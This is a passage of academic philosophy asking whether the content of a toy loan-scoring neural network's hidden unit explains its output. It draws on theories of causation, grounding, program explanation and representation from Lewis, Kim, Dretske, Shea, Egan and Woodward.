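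Lewis's argument uses his own theory of causation, on which one event depends causally on another, distinct event if the first would not have occurred without the second. Suppose that Xanthippe's becoming a widow at exactly the time she did is an event. If it had not occurred, Socrates would not have died at that time, and his body would not have cooled when it did. The cooling and the widowhood are distinct, so the theory implies that Xanthippe's becoming a widow helped cause the body to cool. Lewis avoided this result by denying that the widowhood is an event.

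Kim has a good reply. He can keep the event and reject Lewis's theory of causation. He holds that a law must connect cause and effect, and no law connects wives being widowed with bodies cooling. The counterfactual can then be true without being causal, as Kim says of such cases. The counterfactual is also open to doubt, because if Xanthippe had not become a widow that day, perhaps Socrates would have lived, but perhaps they would have divorced before he died. Lewis's objection is therefore strong only for people who already accept his account of causation, and he openly wanted a theory of events to go with it.

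Even so, the idea that there is only one event is attractive when the second description comes from a social practice. A blog post, *Is the death of Socrates the cause of Xanthippes becoming a widow*, compares the case with the British monarch ennobling people by tapping them on the shoulder with a sword. The writer sees no reason to count an ennobling in addition to the tap, which only has a meaning in its social context. Lewis thought much the same about signing a cheque. The movement of the pen is an event, but it is a signing only *accidentally*, since that very movement could have occurred in a world without banks.

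On Lewis's view, then, the loan network's output of 1 is one event that happens to be a refusal, and h's activation is one event that happens to be a registering of credit risk. The registering of credit risk therefore causes the output, because it is the activation. But this does little to show that the content matters to the output, as another of Lewis's examples illustrates. We can truly say that Nero's fiddling while Rome burned made some strings vibrate, but it did so because it was a fiddling, and the fire had nothing to do with the vibration.

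Lewis and Kim are also closer than they first appear. Lewis denied that Xanthippe's widowhood is an event, but he accepted as true that she became a widow, and he thought this truth had an explanation. He gave one explanation that he called non-causal, that she was married to Socrates when he died, and one that he called causal, that the Athenians made Socrates drink hemlock. If we replace the marriage with the bank's rules, both philosophers could accept the resulting explanation of the refusal. The output is a refusal because it is a 1 and the bank's rules treat a 1 as a refusal. It makes little difference to this explanation whether we call the refusal a second event or a further truth about the first one.

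### Explaining by causal history

Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunken driver, as well as the driver's upbringing and the building of the road. An explanation may pick out one of these causes or give much vaguer information. Lewis thought that even the seemingly empty remark that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" is somewhat informative, because it rules out the possibility that opium is inert and its sellers secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug.

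This standard is loose enough that content-level explanations may meet it. Someone who learns that the network refused an applicant because it registered a high credit risk can infer that the inputs came from her financial record rather than, say, from a random number generator. That is information about the causal history of the output. It also suggests why it would be a mistake to say that h registers her star sign, which would wrongly imply that her date of birth was among the inputs. So Lewis could count "because of her credit risk" as a causal explanation of the 1, even if being about credit is not what makes h produce it.

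Too many things may pass the test. *There May Yet Be Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)* makes this kind of complaint about a more recent theory, and discusses the barometer. A falling barometer is evidence about the causes of the coming storm, because it rules out histories in which the air pressure stayed high, but it does not explain the storm. The content of h might likewise be good evidence of what the causes were without being part of the explanation.

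The theory criticised there is from Bradford Skow's *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?*, which defends a causal view like Lewis's. Skow holds that a fact at least partly causally explains an event if it is about what causes the event had, if any, or about what it would have taken for some alternative to occur instead. He added the second clause because of examples like a pan of water on a stove. If we know how the water's temperature depends on the position of the knob, we understand why it is at 80 degrees better than if we know only that the knob is half-way round. The formula for h gives us this sort of knowledge about the loan network, for example that an applicant with one year of steady income would have got the loan with two missed payments or fewer. "Because of her credit risk" gives a rough version of the same information, that someone less risky would have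 got the loan.

Skow uses this theory to argue that several famous examples of non-causal explanation are causal after all, or are not explanations. Lewis discussed a collapsing star that stops shrinking because, supposedly, the laws of physics allow no smaller state. On this account nothing stopped the star, and Lewis took the absence of a cause to be information about its causal history. Skow replies that the physics is wrong. Smaller states are available, and the star stops because outward pressure from its electrons balances gravity. When an event seems to have a non-causal explanation, it is probably worth checking for a missed cause.

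None of this threatens Kim's use of the widow, however, because Skow makes an exception at the start for *in-virtue-of* explanations, in which one fact obtains in virtue of another. For example, a chemist explains why a pane of glass is fragile by describing its molecular structure. Skow considers such explanations obviously non-causal. Unlike Lewis, he thinks they can apply to events as well as facts, because he allows that almost every fact has a corresponding event. Skow does not discuss Xanthippe, but if a woman is a widow in virtue of anything, it is her husband's death, so he seems to concede all that Kim needs.

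David-Hillel Ruben's *Explaining Explanation* (2013, first published in 1990) gives Kim more direct support. Ruben wants to restore causation to our account of explanation, but he denies that every explanation of a particular fact is causal. Some of his exceptions are identities. If the temperature of a gas just is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, we can explain why the gas is hot by saying how fast its molecules are moving, even though nothing causes itself. Ruben adds that facts explain one another only when we describe them in the right terms. This fits the loan network well. Even if the 1 and the refusal are a single event, "because 5 minus 1 is 4" is a poor answer to someone asking about a loan. But a suitable description isn't enough, since an applicant would also understand "because of her star sign".

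*There are Non‐Causal Explanations of Particular Events* (2016) also defends non-causal explanation, but without relying on in-virtue-of cases. It starts from the idea that we always explain why one thing happened rather than another, and that this contrast picks out what made the difference. If what made the difference is not a cause, the explanation is non-causal, however much causal information comes with it. The networks can illustrate this. If we ask why one applicant was refused a loan while another got one, the difference lies in their numbers, which are causes of the output. If we ask why the 1 was a refusal at the bank while the same 1 was not a refusal in the field, the numbers make no difference. The bank's rules do, and they can make the 1 a refusal without acting on it.

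### A kind of causation after all?

Other philosophers accept that the death determines the widowhood but see this relation as closer to causation. Many of them now discuss it as *grounding*, the relation that holds when one fact obtains in virtue of another. Jonathan Schaffer treats causation and grounding as two species of one general relation of directed determination. He points out that both are productive, run in one direction and are backed by non-accidental generalisations. Alastair Wilson goes further in *Metaphysical Causation* (2018), arguing that grounding is a type of causation and giving it the kind of counterfactual and interventionist treatment that others have given to ordinary causes. Socrates' death would then be a metaphysical cause of the widowhood.

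This would remove one reason for calling the link non-causal. Kim relied on the absence of a mechanism between the prison and the house, but Wilson can reply that only ordinary causation needs a mechanism.

Sara Bernstein's *Grounding Is Not Causation* (2016) argues against assimilating grounding to causation. She considers the similarities superficial. Causes come before their effects, whereas grounding holds at a single time, and some kinds of causation, such as pre-emption, seem to have no counterpart in grounding. If two people poison the same man and one poison kills him before the other can take effect, the slower poison was on its way to causing the death when the faster one pre-empted it. It is hard to think of anything that was on its way to making Xanthippe a widow, in the sense in which Socrates' death made her one, when his death pre-empted it.

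Bernstein's point about time seems right for the widow, although Wilson could reply that it only shows how metaphysical causes differ from ordinary ones. The dispute is then partly about how widely to use the word "cause". A wider use would not help a defender of content here, because even if the 1 and the bank's rules metaphysically cause the output to be a refusal, the refusal is still the effect of the number, not a cause.

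### Which way the determination runs

The loan applicant is in much the same position as Xanthippe. When the 1 appears on the bank's computer, the applicant becomes a rejected applicant, wherever she is and whether or not anyone has told her.

The bank's rules make the 1 a refusal, but on an externalist view it may also take the network's training to make it a verdict about *credit*. In *Making AI Intelligible*, the developers train SmartCredit on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor. With different training data, the same initial program could have ended up judging people's political affiliation. One of the book's starting thoughts is that SmartCredit's outputs are about high risk because of its causal history. This "because" looks like a case of Kim's non-causal determination. The history contains many causes, but it need not cause the output to be about risk, just as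 the births of a man's child and grandchild do not cause him to be a grandfather.

So several facts about one output have different sources:

| Fact | What fixes it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The output is 1 | inputs, weights and threshold | by a calculation, which a chip carries out causally |
| The output is a refusal | the 1 and the bank's rules | non-causally |
| The output is about credit | the 1, the training history and perhaps the bank's use of it | non-causally |
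| The output is correct | what it says and whether the applicant would have defaulted | non-causally |

The training history caused the weights, so it is part of the causal history of the 1. It also helps to make the 1 a verdict about credit. These two roles don't show that the content helped produce the number. In Lewis's example, Socrates' death caused his body to cool and made Xanthippe a widow, but her being a widow did not cool the body.

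The same caution applies to the claim that h's being about credit determines that the output is a refusal. Both facts seem to depend on things outside h and the output. Similarly, Socrates' death left Xanthippe a widow and her sons fatherless, but neither of these facts determined the other. If the bank replaced h with a unit that registered star signs and kept its rules, a 1 would still be a refusal. It would no longer be a refusal *on grounds of credit*, and h's content does help to determine that. But this is close to being true by definition, since a refusal on grounds of credit is one that comes from a state about credit.

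Supervenience is one candidate for a non-causal relation from content to the number itself, but the number does not supervene on the content, since several different activations can register a high risk. We could choose a finer content, such as "a risk of degree 4", and add the code in which this network records degrees of risk. We could then work out that the activation is 4, but being able to work out one fact from another does not settle which depends on which. In another of Wieland and Weber's examples, the proposition that a flagpole is 10 metres tall is true because the flagpole is 10 metres tall. Each fact guarantees the other, but nobody thinks that the flagpole is that tall because the proposition is true.

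One way to find the direction of determination is to ask how someone could change each fact. A friend could have prevented Xanthippe from becoming a widow by helping Socrates escape. A divorce would also have prevented this, but it would not have saved his life. The content depends on the number in the same way that the widowhood depends on the death. An engineer who changes the 1 to a 0 also turns the refusal into an offer. But the bank could stop the 1 from being a refusal by changing its rules, or stop h from being about credit by sending the network to the farm and retraining it to the same weights. In either case, inputs of 5 and 1 would still produce an output of 1.

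Kim's other non-causal relations run in the same direction. The bank refuses people by outputting a 1, not the other way round. If the refusal is a whole that includes the number and the bank's rules, then facts about the number help explain facts about the refusal, because facts about parts explain facts about wholes. Identity would run in both directions, but the case of the twins has already ruled it out.

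The one relation that does run from a content-laden description to the number is implication, which is too trivial to be useful. Lewis considered somebody who says hello too loudly. In his view, there is an event that is essentially a loud hello, and it implies a less specific event that is essentially just a hello. Likewise, "h has an activation of 4 and is about credit" implies "h has an activation of 4". Lewis would say that this relation is not causal, because the events are not distinct, and he would probably reject the event that includes being about credit as too extrinsic anyway. More importantly, the implication explains nothing. Nobody says hello *because* they say hello loudly, and the mention of credit plays no role in the implication.

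Content does better with the last row of the table, because whether an output is correct depends on its content. A 1 at the bank is a mistake if the applicant would have repaid the loan, while a 1 in the field is a mistake if the crop did not need water. Here content determines something without causing it, as Kim's account allows. Content therefore helps determine how often each network is right, but it does so by fixing what counts as right, and it does not determine why the network so often succeeds. If a fault in the chip produced a 0 for an applicant whom h had registered as a high risk, the content would make that 0 the wrong answer but would do nothing to prevent it.

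A monarch taps a shoulder *because* the tap will count as an ennobling, so its meaning seems to explain why it happens. It does so through her knowledge of the practice and her wish to ennoble somebody, which come before the tap and help to cause it. The loan network has no such knowledge when it subtracts 1 from 5. If anything plays a similar part, it is training, during which the developers' procedure kept the weights whose outputs matched the judgments they wanted from the network. Content, or something close to it, would then help to explain the number, but through causes in the network's past.

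## Accounts on which content explains without producing the output

Someone can accept that h does not produce the 1 in virtue of being about credit and still think that its being about credit explains something. It is hard to say what it explains. The main proposals differ over what needs explaining, and they look most plausible when they aim to explain something other than the output on a single occasion.

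### Ensuring that a cause is present

A glass dropped on a stone floor breaks because it is fragile. On a common view, some feature of its molecular structure causes the breaking, and to be fragile is just to have some such structure. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call an explanation by fragility a *program explanation*. The more general property ensures that some efficacious property is present, somewhat as a computer program ensures that certain things happen in a machine without itself moving any electrons. A *process explanation* identifies the efficacious property. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates the difference with a square peg that won't go into a round hole of the same area. The physical properties of the wood block the peg, but we learn from its squareness, as we might not from a description of the wood, that a brass peg of the same shape would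 have stuck too.

Jackson and Pettit introduced the distinction to protect externalist content, the subject of their *Functionalism and Broad Content* (1988). In the loan network, the fact to be explained would be that the output is 1. Content would help explain this because h's activation is 2 or more whenever h registers a high credit risk, and any such activation leads to an output of 1.

But it is doubtful that the content ensures any of this. The engineer's replacement unit, which computes max(0, s − m), registered a high risk with an activation of 0, so registering a high risk does not by itself ensure an activation of 2 or more. A supporter can reply that fragility doesn't by itself ensure that a glass breaks either, since somebody also has to drop it. We take the drop for granted when we explain the break by the glass's fragility, and we may do the same with the network's code and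 threshold. Given those, the content does ensure a suitable activation.

But this makes ensuring too easy. Being a fragile glass bought in Vienna also ensures that a glass has a structure that breaks, and nobody thinks the purchase helps to explain the breakage. For an externalist, registering a high credit risk consists in having an activation of at least 2 and the right history or surroundings. The history or surroundings seem as irrelevant to explaining the output as the purchase is to explaining the breakage. In *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, Bliss and Fernandez (2010) argue on general grounds that Jackson and Pettit's framework works for higher-level properties but not for higher-order ones. If they draw that line where Kim did, content is higher-order, because the activation and the content are properties of the same unit.

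Jackson and Pettit's idea does better when the explanation has to cover several networks. Suppose a second bank's network computes s − m and refuses anyone who scores −2 or less, while a third bank's network uses rent arrears and existing debts instead of missed payments. All three networks refuse the same applicant. They have no activation in common, and the third does not compare m with s. But each registered a high credit risk, and training has fitted each network's output to its own code. The content is needed here because nothing else groups the three cases together. However, the explanandum is now the refusal rather than a particular output value, since the second bank might well use a 0 to refuse people. Content also ensures a refusal only in properly trained networks, so the explanation depends on a further explanation of how the wiring came to suit the code.

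Shea points out that if only lowest-level properties are causally efficacious, a worry familiar from Kim's argument, then explanations by neural firing are program explanations too. Some people will feel that program explanations are inferior to causal ones, but that would then be true of neural explanations as well.

### Patterns and predictions

Someone who plays against a chess program can usually expect it to move its queen out of danger, even if she knows nothing about its code. She treats the program as if it wanted to win and knew the rules, and asks what it would be sensible for it to do. Daniel Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*, and John Zerilli has since applied the idea to machine-learning systems. As Shea reports, Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that someone who described agents only as collections of molecules could not in practice predict what they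 do, and would also miss patterns that are there whether or not anyone notices them. On Dennett's view, beliefs belong to the whole system, and a content needs no inner vehicle of its own, such as a unit like h.

We can put a number on such a pattern. Suppose the bank's network has scored 1,000 applicants. It refused 200, of whom 180 would have defaulted, and lent to 800, of whom 40 defaulted. We would be right about 940 applicants if we predicted that it would refuse exactly those who would default, but about only 800 if we predicted that it would always lend. Now suppose that the farmer's network, on its unusual soil, opened the valve on 200 of 1,000 occasions, and that the crop needed water on 100 of those 200 and on 100 of the other 800. We would be right 800 times if we predicted that it would open the valve exactly when the crop needed water, and also 800 times if we predicted that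 it would never open it. Although the two networks do the same arithmetic, describing them by their purpose helps us predict only the bank's.

A prediction may not explain an outcome, because it can be right for reasons unrelated to why the outcome occurred. The applicant's default cannot have made the network refuse her, since it would have come later and, because the bank refused her, never happened. We could also reason in the other direction, using the refusals to predict who would have defaulted. And a mistaken content may predict just as well as the correct one. If nearly all the risky borrowers happen to live in the north of the city, "it refuses people whom it takes to be northerners" will be right almost as often as "it refuses people whom it takes to be bad risks".

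Dennett's defenders can answer the last point by considering hypothetical cases. If a risky borrower moved to the south, the network would still refuse her, but if her record were clean, it would grant the loan. The description in terms of risk gets these cases right and the one about northerners does not. This is a good answer, but it relies on facts about what the output depends on, and these facts, more than the success of the forecasts, make the description explanatory. The pattern itself also seems to need an explanation, because it is surprising that a subtraction should match people's later behaviour 940 times in 1,000, and a neater description of the match does not explain why it occurs.

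### How a correlation shapes a weight

Fred Dretske's theory is about where such matches come from. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, introduces it with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the room falls below 68 degrees. The fall in temperature is the *triggering cause*. The *structuring cause* is what somebody did earlier in connecting the thermostat to the heater, and it explains why a fall in temperature turns on the heater rather than something else. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, defines structuring causes as events that cause a triggering cause to produce its effect. In his example, moving a computer mouse triggers the motion of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

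Dretske thought that citing someone's reasons explains why an inner state *causes* a bodily movement, rather than explaining the movement itself. For the loan network, the fact to be explained would be that a high activation of h produces a 1. On his account, an inner state at first merely indicates something, as smoke indicates fire. If learning then connects the state to some output *because* of what it indicates, the state acquires the function of indicating it. This function gives the state its content, and Dretske held that the content helps to explain why the state now has the effects it does.

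A network with a single weight is enough to show the process at work. It predicts y from x by multiplying x by its weight w, so its prediction is wx. Let x be 1 if a past borrower had missed payments and −1 if not, let y be 1 if the borrower went on to default and −1 if not, and suppose that both values of each are equally common. Take the error, or *loss*, to be ½(y − wx)². Its slope with respect to w is −x(y − wx). Training moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. With a *learning rate* of 0.1, the step is a tenth of the slope:

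new w = w + 0.1·x(y − wx)

At the start w = 0, so the first change is simply 0.1·xy. The product xy is 1 when x and y agree, and −1 when they don't. If they agree for 90% of borrowers, xy is on average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the expected first change, 0.1·E[xy], is 0.08. If they agree only half the time, the average is 0 and so is the expected change. Because x² is always 1, the rule simplifies to

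new w = 0.9w + 0.1·xy

In the 90% case, the expected weight reaches about 0.52 after ten borrowers and then rises slowly towards 0.8, which is also the correlation between x and y. In the 50% case, it stays at 0.

So a fact about borrowers shapes the weight: missed payments now push the prediction up because they went with default among the borrowers in the records. The assumption that the values are equally common matters because, if x were 1 for everybody and 90% of borrowers defaulted, x and y would still agree 90% of the time. The first change would still average 0.08, although x would not distinguish borrowers who defaulted from those who didn't.

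Dretske's definition of indication has to be loosened to apply to this case. Ludwig explains that, on this definition, a state indicates something only if the probability of that thing is one, given the state and certain background conditions. Missed payments don't meet this standard, because in a tenth of cases either missed payments or default occurs without the other. Shea mentions Peter Godfrey-Smith's objection that natural selection often makes use of weaker correlations, and the calculation shows that training does too.

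Once w is 0.8, an applicant with missed payments gets a prediction of 0.8, and she would get the same prediction if the weight had come from a random number generator. The weight's history is therefore irrelevant to why the prediction is 0.8. But Dretske was asking why missed payments raise the prediction at all, and saying that w is 0.8 does not answer that, because it only restates the fact in numbers.

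According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), many critics complained that Dretske had explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, when they wanted to know what content does each time a particular state causes a particular movement. The article argues that the metaphysics Dretske used for behaviour can be extended to mental states themselves. The critics' complaint is fair if the applicant wants to know only why she was refused and somebody else was not, because the same history lies behind both outcomes. But an applicant who asks why the network turned her down is often also asking about its wiring, because she wants to know why missed payments should count against anyone.

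Ludwig raises a deeper objection. On Dretske's theory, a state has content only after learning has connected it to an output, so the content comes too late to explain the connection. At the first step of training x has no function, and the 0.08 comes entirely from the correlation. The correlation also maintains the weight later, after x has acquired a function. Under the update rule, if the correlation disappeared, the expected weight would shrink by a tenth with each new borrower, whatever function x had acquired, and would fall from 0.8 to about 0.28 after ten borrowers.

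A defender could say that content identifies the real causes. When we learn that x is about default, we learn which correlation trained the network. Ludwig finds it mysterious why we should go through the content when we could just mention the correlation. With one weight and two columns of data, there is no reason to. With billions of weights, and training data that nobody has read in full, a brief statement of which correlation mattered might be very useful. But content would then only identify a structuring cause rather than be one, so if Ludwig is right, content does less than Dretske claimed.

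Ludwig also objects that the same belief can lead to many kinds of behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want, so it is hard to see how learning could have recruited the belief to cause any particular movement. Dretske could say that learning fits the state for a role among other states, but Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could do this. Network training is more promising. With a second input, the change to the first weight would be 0.1·x₁(y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂), which depends on what the second input already contributes. In a large network, the same kind of procedure adjusts very many weights to one another.

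Ludwig also argues that reinforcement responds only to what reaches the learner, not to the distant facts that a belief is about. This applies fully to networks. In the example, y is an entry in the bank's records. If a clerk had recorded the defaults wrongly, the network would have learned the clerk's mistakes. The training history therefore explains why x predicts the entries in the records, but we need a further argument to show that x is about default rather than about those entries.

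### A network that came about by chance

Ludwig asks us to imagine someone, perhaps oneself, who has existed for only five minutes. We would still explain this person's actions by their reasons, even though they have no history of learning. He concludes that ordinary explanations by reasons can't be about histories of learning.

A network with the wrong sort of history is easier to find. Suppose the clerk has accidentally shuffled the outcomes in the records, so that x and y now agree only half the time. By luck, they agree for all of the first twelve borrowers, which has a 1 in 4,096 chance of happening. Training on these twelve records raises w from 0 to about 0.72, and the bank stops there. Another bank trains a network on records in the right order and ends up with the same weight. The two networks make the same prediction for every applicant, so they do equally well. On Dretske's theory,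 only the second network has a state that means anything about default.

This sounds arbitrary if we want to explain a single prediction, and much less so if we want to explain why the networks do well. The second network succeeds with new borrowers because the correlation that shaped its weight also holds among them. The first network's weight owes nothing to that correlation, so there is no common explanation of why it has the weight and why the weight works. It was lucky. (Copying the second network's weight into a new machine would be different, because the copy would have its weight as a result of the original training.)

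Shea discusses a similar case, and his answer is less severe than Dretske's. An earthquake hits an engineer's workshop, and some parts fall together into a machine that runs along the bench and always stops at the same place. A random event then alters one of its registers, and it begins to stop somewhere else. Shea thinks there is no answer to whether the machine has failed or successfully reached a new goal. But suppose the original place has a power source, and the machine has already recharged there a few times. Those visits are part of the reason it is still running, so if it now stops elsewhere, it fails. On this view, the lucky loan network has no content on its first day. If the bank then keeps it in service because its borrowers repay, that history explains why it is still there, and plausibly gives it content.

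Someone who shares Ludwig's intuition about the five-minute-old person will not be satisfied, since Shea still denies that there is content at the start. Shea accepts this consequence, but only for simple systems and for processes below the level of conscious belief. He sets aside the beliefs and desires of persons, for which the intuition is strongest.

### Success and failure

Shea's main idea is that correct representation explains why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails. In the designed version of his example, a machine has a register, r, that tracks its position along a line. The machine subtracts r from a fixed number t, and the difference drives the wheels. If the power source is at 10 and t is 10, then from position 3 the difference is 7, and the machine moves forward until the difference reaches 0. If somebody pushes it back, it returns. If a fault makes r read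 2 too high, the machine stops at 8, where r reads 10, and its battery runs down because r misrepresented its position.

Shea keeps this explanation from being circular by defining success without mentioning content, rather than as acting on a correct representation. Reaching the power source counts as success because the machine does so reliably from many starting points, and because having done so before helps to explain why it is still running. At the bank, success could mean lending to people who repay. Content is used to explain *how* the system succeeds. Its inner states correlate with the relevant facts, and it processes those states in a way that suits the task.

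Shea admits that with some mechanisms we would lose nothing by leaving content out and following the chain of causes from the inputs through the vehicles to the outputs. When someone fires a rifle, a finger moves, the trigger moves, the firing pin shoots forward and the charge ignites. Saying that the pin "represents" the finger's movement would only relabel these steps. But when a monkey picks the fuller of two buckets, many patterns of light or sound can carry the same number of objects to its brain, and it can take hold of the bucket with many different movements. If we trace these one by one, we miss what they have in common, which appears only when we relate them to the objects in the buckets. Shea compares tracing only the causes to watching a teenager's thumbs during a video game without being able to see the screen.

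By this test, the loan network is close to the rifle. Its input is always two numbers and its output is always a 1 or a 0, so "it registered a high risk" adds little to "m exceeded s by at least 2". A language model that worked out the same risk from bank statements in one case and a rambling letter in another would be a much better example of content adding to an explanation, because the inputs would have almost nothing in common except what they reveal about the borrower. So if Shea is right, content explains more in large, flexible networks than in those simple enough to write on one line.

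A sceptic may accept all of this and still ask why we need the word "content". Shea's theory builds content out of correlation, function and inner processing, so we could cite those instead. He replies that citing them separately makes the explanation very complicated and misses the fact that they tend to occur together because learning and natural selection both favour mechanisms that keep track of the world. If the sceptic cites the whole cluster but refuses to call it representation, only the label is in dispute. That seems right, but it defends content only to the extent that content *is* the cluster, and it gives aboutness no further explanatory role.

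Shea holds that content figures in program explanations and is therefore at least relevant, but he remains neutral on whether it is also efficacious.

### Theory and gloss

Frances Egan agrees with much of this description of how systems work but does not think that content belongs in the explanation. Her *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) argues that psychology can explain things that involve the outside world even if it identifies the inner states that explain them without reference to that world. Her later argument is about what scientists do when they say that a brain state represents something. Heemskerk's *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025), published in *Philosophy of Science*, defends content but sets out Egan's argument in detail.

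Egan distinguishes the *theory proper*, which explains a capacity, from the *gloss*, which helps people understand the theory. The theory proper of a visual system, for example, specifies the mathematical function the system computes, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and an "ecological component", which usually describes how inner states reliably correlate with features of the surroundings. Egan thinks these are enough to explain why the system succeeds and why it occasionally fails. Content would belong to the theory proper only if scientists distinguished inner states partly by their contents, and if some natural relation, rather than the scientists' convenience, determined those contents.

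In her view it meets neither. Scientists tell the states apart by the functions they compute, which can stay the same while the content changes, as in the extreme case of the loan and irrigation networks. A state that correlates with faces also correlates with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line. A scientist who says it represents faces has chosen the description readers will find most helpful.

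Egan's disagreement with Shea is narrower than it looks. Both would cite the correlation between missed payments and defaults to explain the bank's success, since Egan's ecological component includes such correlations. Shea counts a system's context as one of its properties and holds that it fixes the content, whereas Egan treats a change of context as a reason to describe the same computation differently. If an applicant asked why the network is usually right, they would give almost the same facts but disagree about which of them to call content.

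A gloss can also be more useful than the word suggests. In *Evaluating Neural Representations*, Chirimuuta sets aside whether neural representations exist and asks what scientists gain by talking about them. A neuron's firing has many causes, including the neurons before it, the chemistry of the cell and the light on the retina. Saying that the neuron represents an edge picks out the edge and leaves out the causes in between. Chirimuuta compares this with two ways to explain why a warbler starts migrating on a certain day. One cites a change in its hormones, and the other cites the food at its destination, which explains why warblers migrate at all. Similarly, "h registers her credit risk" cites the applicant's finances and leaves out the keyboard, the cable and the voltages. On this account, content talk can simplify an explanation by directing attention to a distant cause, whether or not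 Egan is right.

### Two kinds of face cell

Heemskerk accepts both of Egan's conditions and argues that content sometimes meets them. The main example is an experiment by Le Chang and Doris Tsao (2017) on how monkeys' brains represent faces. Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces and used statistics to find the 25 ways in which the shapes varied most. They used another 25 numbers for appearance, such as the texture and colour of the skin, so each face was described by 50 numbers. They found that a cell's response to a face is close to a *dot product*, the sum of the face's 50 numbers after each is multiplied by a number characteristic of the cell. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance.

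Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao must have told the two kinds of cell apart by content, not by the function they compute, since both compute a dot product. Egan can reply that two dot products can still be different functions. Suppose that a face had only two numbers, 3 for shape and 2 for appearance. A cell that multiplies these by 1 and 0 responds with 3, and one that multiplies them by 0 and 1 responds with 2. Heemskerk allows that one could count these functions as different, but replies that only a cell's responses to actual faces, and no mathematical principle, determine the numbers it multiplies by. That is true, but it is equally true of the weights in the loan network, which also came from the world. It shows that we need the world to explain why a cell computes the function it does, but it doesn't show that we need the world to say which function that is.

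Heemskerk bases the condition about natural relations on what the rest of the brain can use. A scientist with good equipment can often extract more from a neuron's firing than the neurons connected to it can. If the content were whatever the scientist could extract, it might change without making any difference to the animal. Heemskerk therefore restricts it to what earlier parts of the system can detect and later parts can decode. The same restriction applies to the loan network. We can tell from h = 4 that the applicant's risk is of degree 4, but the threshold treats 4 and 5 alike. By Heemskerk's standard, h represents that the risk is high, and only we can decode its degree. As Heemskerk admits, Chang and Tsao mostly studied what they could decode themselves, and their hypothesis that the monkey's brain does the same needs further testing.

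The twins are harder for this account. The threshold extracts the same thing from h in the bank and in the field, so decoding does not distinguish credit from water. Heemskerk considers a case in which sounds replace the shapes of faces and the cells come to represent sounds. The monkey then either can no longer recognise faces or recognises them in a new way, and Heemskerk counts both as changes to the system itself. But if the sounds supplied the same numbers as the shapes had, the cells could go on computing as before. The change would be in how the system is connected to the world, which Egan's account already covers in its ecological component.

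Heemskerk's standard also requires the content to be precisely defined. Chang and Tsao gave "shape" an exact technical definition but never defined "face", so Heemskerk concludes that talk of these cells as representing *faces* is a gloss after all. The same standard can be applied to the loan network. "Missed payments exceed years of steady income by at least 2" is precise enough to test, but "credit risk" is not unless the bank defines it, for example as a given chance of default within two years. Until the bank does so, even someone who accepts this defence of content could tell the applicant only that her missed payments outnumbered her steady years, and would have to count the statement that she is a credit risk as a gloss.

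## What formal theories of causation say about content

Both sides have so far argued from examples such as sopranos, aspirins and fragile glasses, without defining "cause". Researchers now have exact definitions of what it is for one variable to cause another, and they apply them to neural networks. We can use these definitions to work out whether the content of h makes a difference to the output, though the result depends on what we hold fixed while we change the content.

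### Interventions and proportional causes

James Woodward's *interventionist* theory, set out in 2003, defines causes by the effects of interventions. An intervention is a change to one variable that affects others only through that variable. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down would not bring on a storm, so the reading does not cause the storm. Pushing the needle counts as an intervention on the barometer, but lowering the air pressure does not, because the pressure also affects the weather by another route.

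*Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake 2024) states the theory in terms of causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value or shows how its value depends on other variables. The loan network is such a model, with the variables m, s, h and the output. One variable is a *direct cause* of another if some intervention on the first would change the second while every other variable is held fixed at some value. The variable h is a direct cause of the output. Missed payments are not, because once we fix h at 4 the output is 1 whatever m is, but they contribute to the output through h. For the applicant with m = 5 and s = 1, h = 4 was also an *actual cause* of the output of 1, because setting h to 1 would have changed the output to 0.

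These definitions don't require a cause to be small or physical. In an example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but its being red is the better explanation, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. Yablo calls a cause *proportional* to its effect if it includes everything the effect required and nothing more. An interventionist can make the same point by noting that changing the triangle from red to some other colour stops the pecking, while changing it from scarlet to some other colour stops the pecking only if the new colour isn't a shade of red.

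The same holds for h. Changing h from 4 to another value may leave the output at 1, as when h is 3, or drop it to 0, as when h is 1. Changing h from at least 2 to less than 2 always drops the output to 0. Let H be the higher-level variable that is "yes" when h is at least 2 and "no" otherwise. By Yablo's standard, H is a better candidate for the cause than the exact activation is. Peter Menzies and Christian List used proportionality in their reply to the exclusion argument, and *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* (Woodward 2014) defends an interventionist reply that differs somewhat from theirs. Proportionality is perhaps best taken as a guide to which cause to cite, since it would be odd to deny that the scarlet made the pigeon peck.

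Proportionality doesn't favour externalist content, at least when we want to explain why the output is 1. "At least 2 and about credit" is to "at least 2" as scarlet is to red, because it adds a detail that wasn't needed for the effect. But when we ask why the three banks with different codes all refused the same applicant, "at least 2" is too narrow, and "registered a high credit risk" is the more proportional explanation.

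### Changing H without changing h

Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that Woodward's definitions rule out higher-level causes such as H. To find out whether H causes the output, we need an intervention on H that affects the output only through H. But H supervenes on the exact activation h, so we cannot change H from "yes" to "no" while holding h fixed. Since h also affects the output, any change to H is also a change to a rival cause. It seems to follow that there are no interventions on H, and that H is not a cause of the output. Unlike Kim's argument, Baumgartner's does not assume the causal closure of the physical, and it threatens the causal status of every property that supervenes on another.

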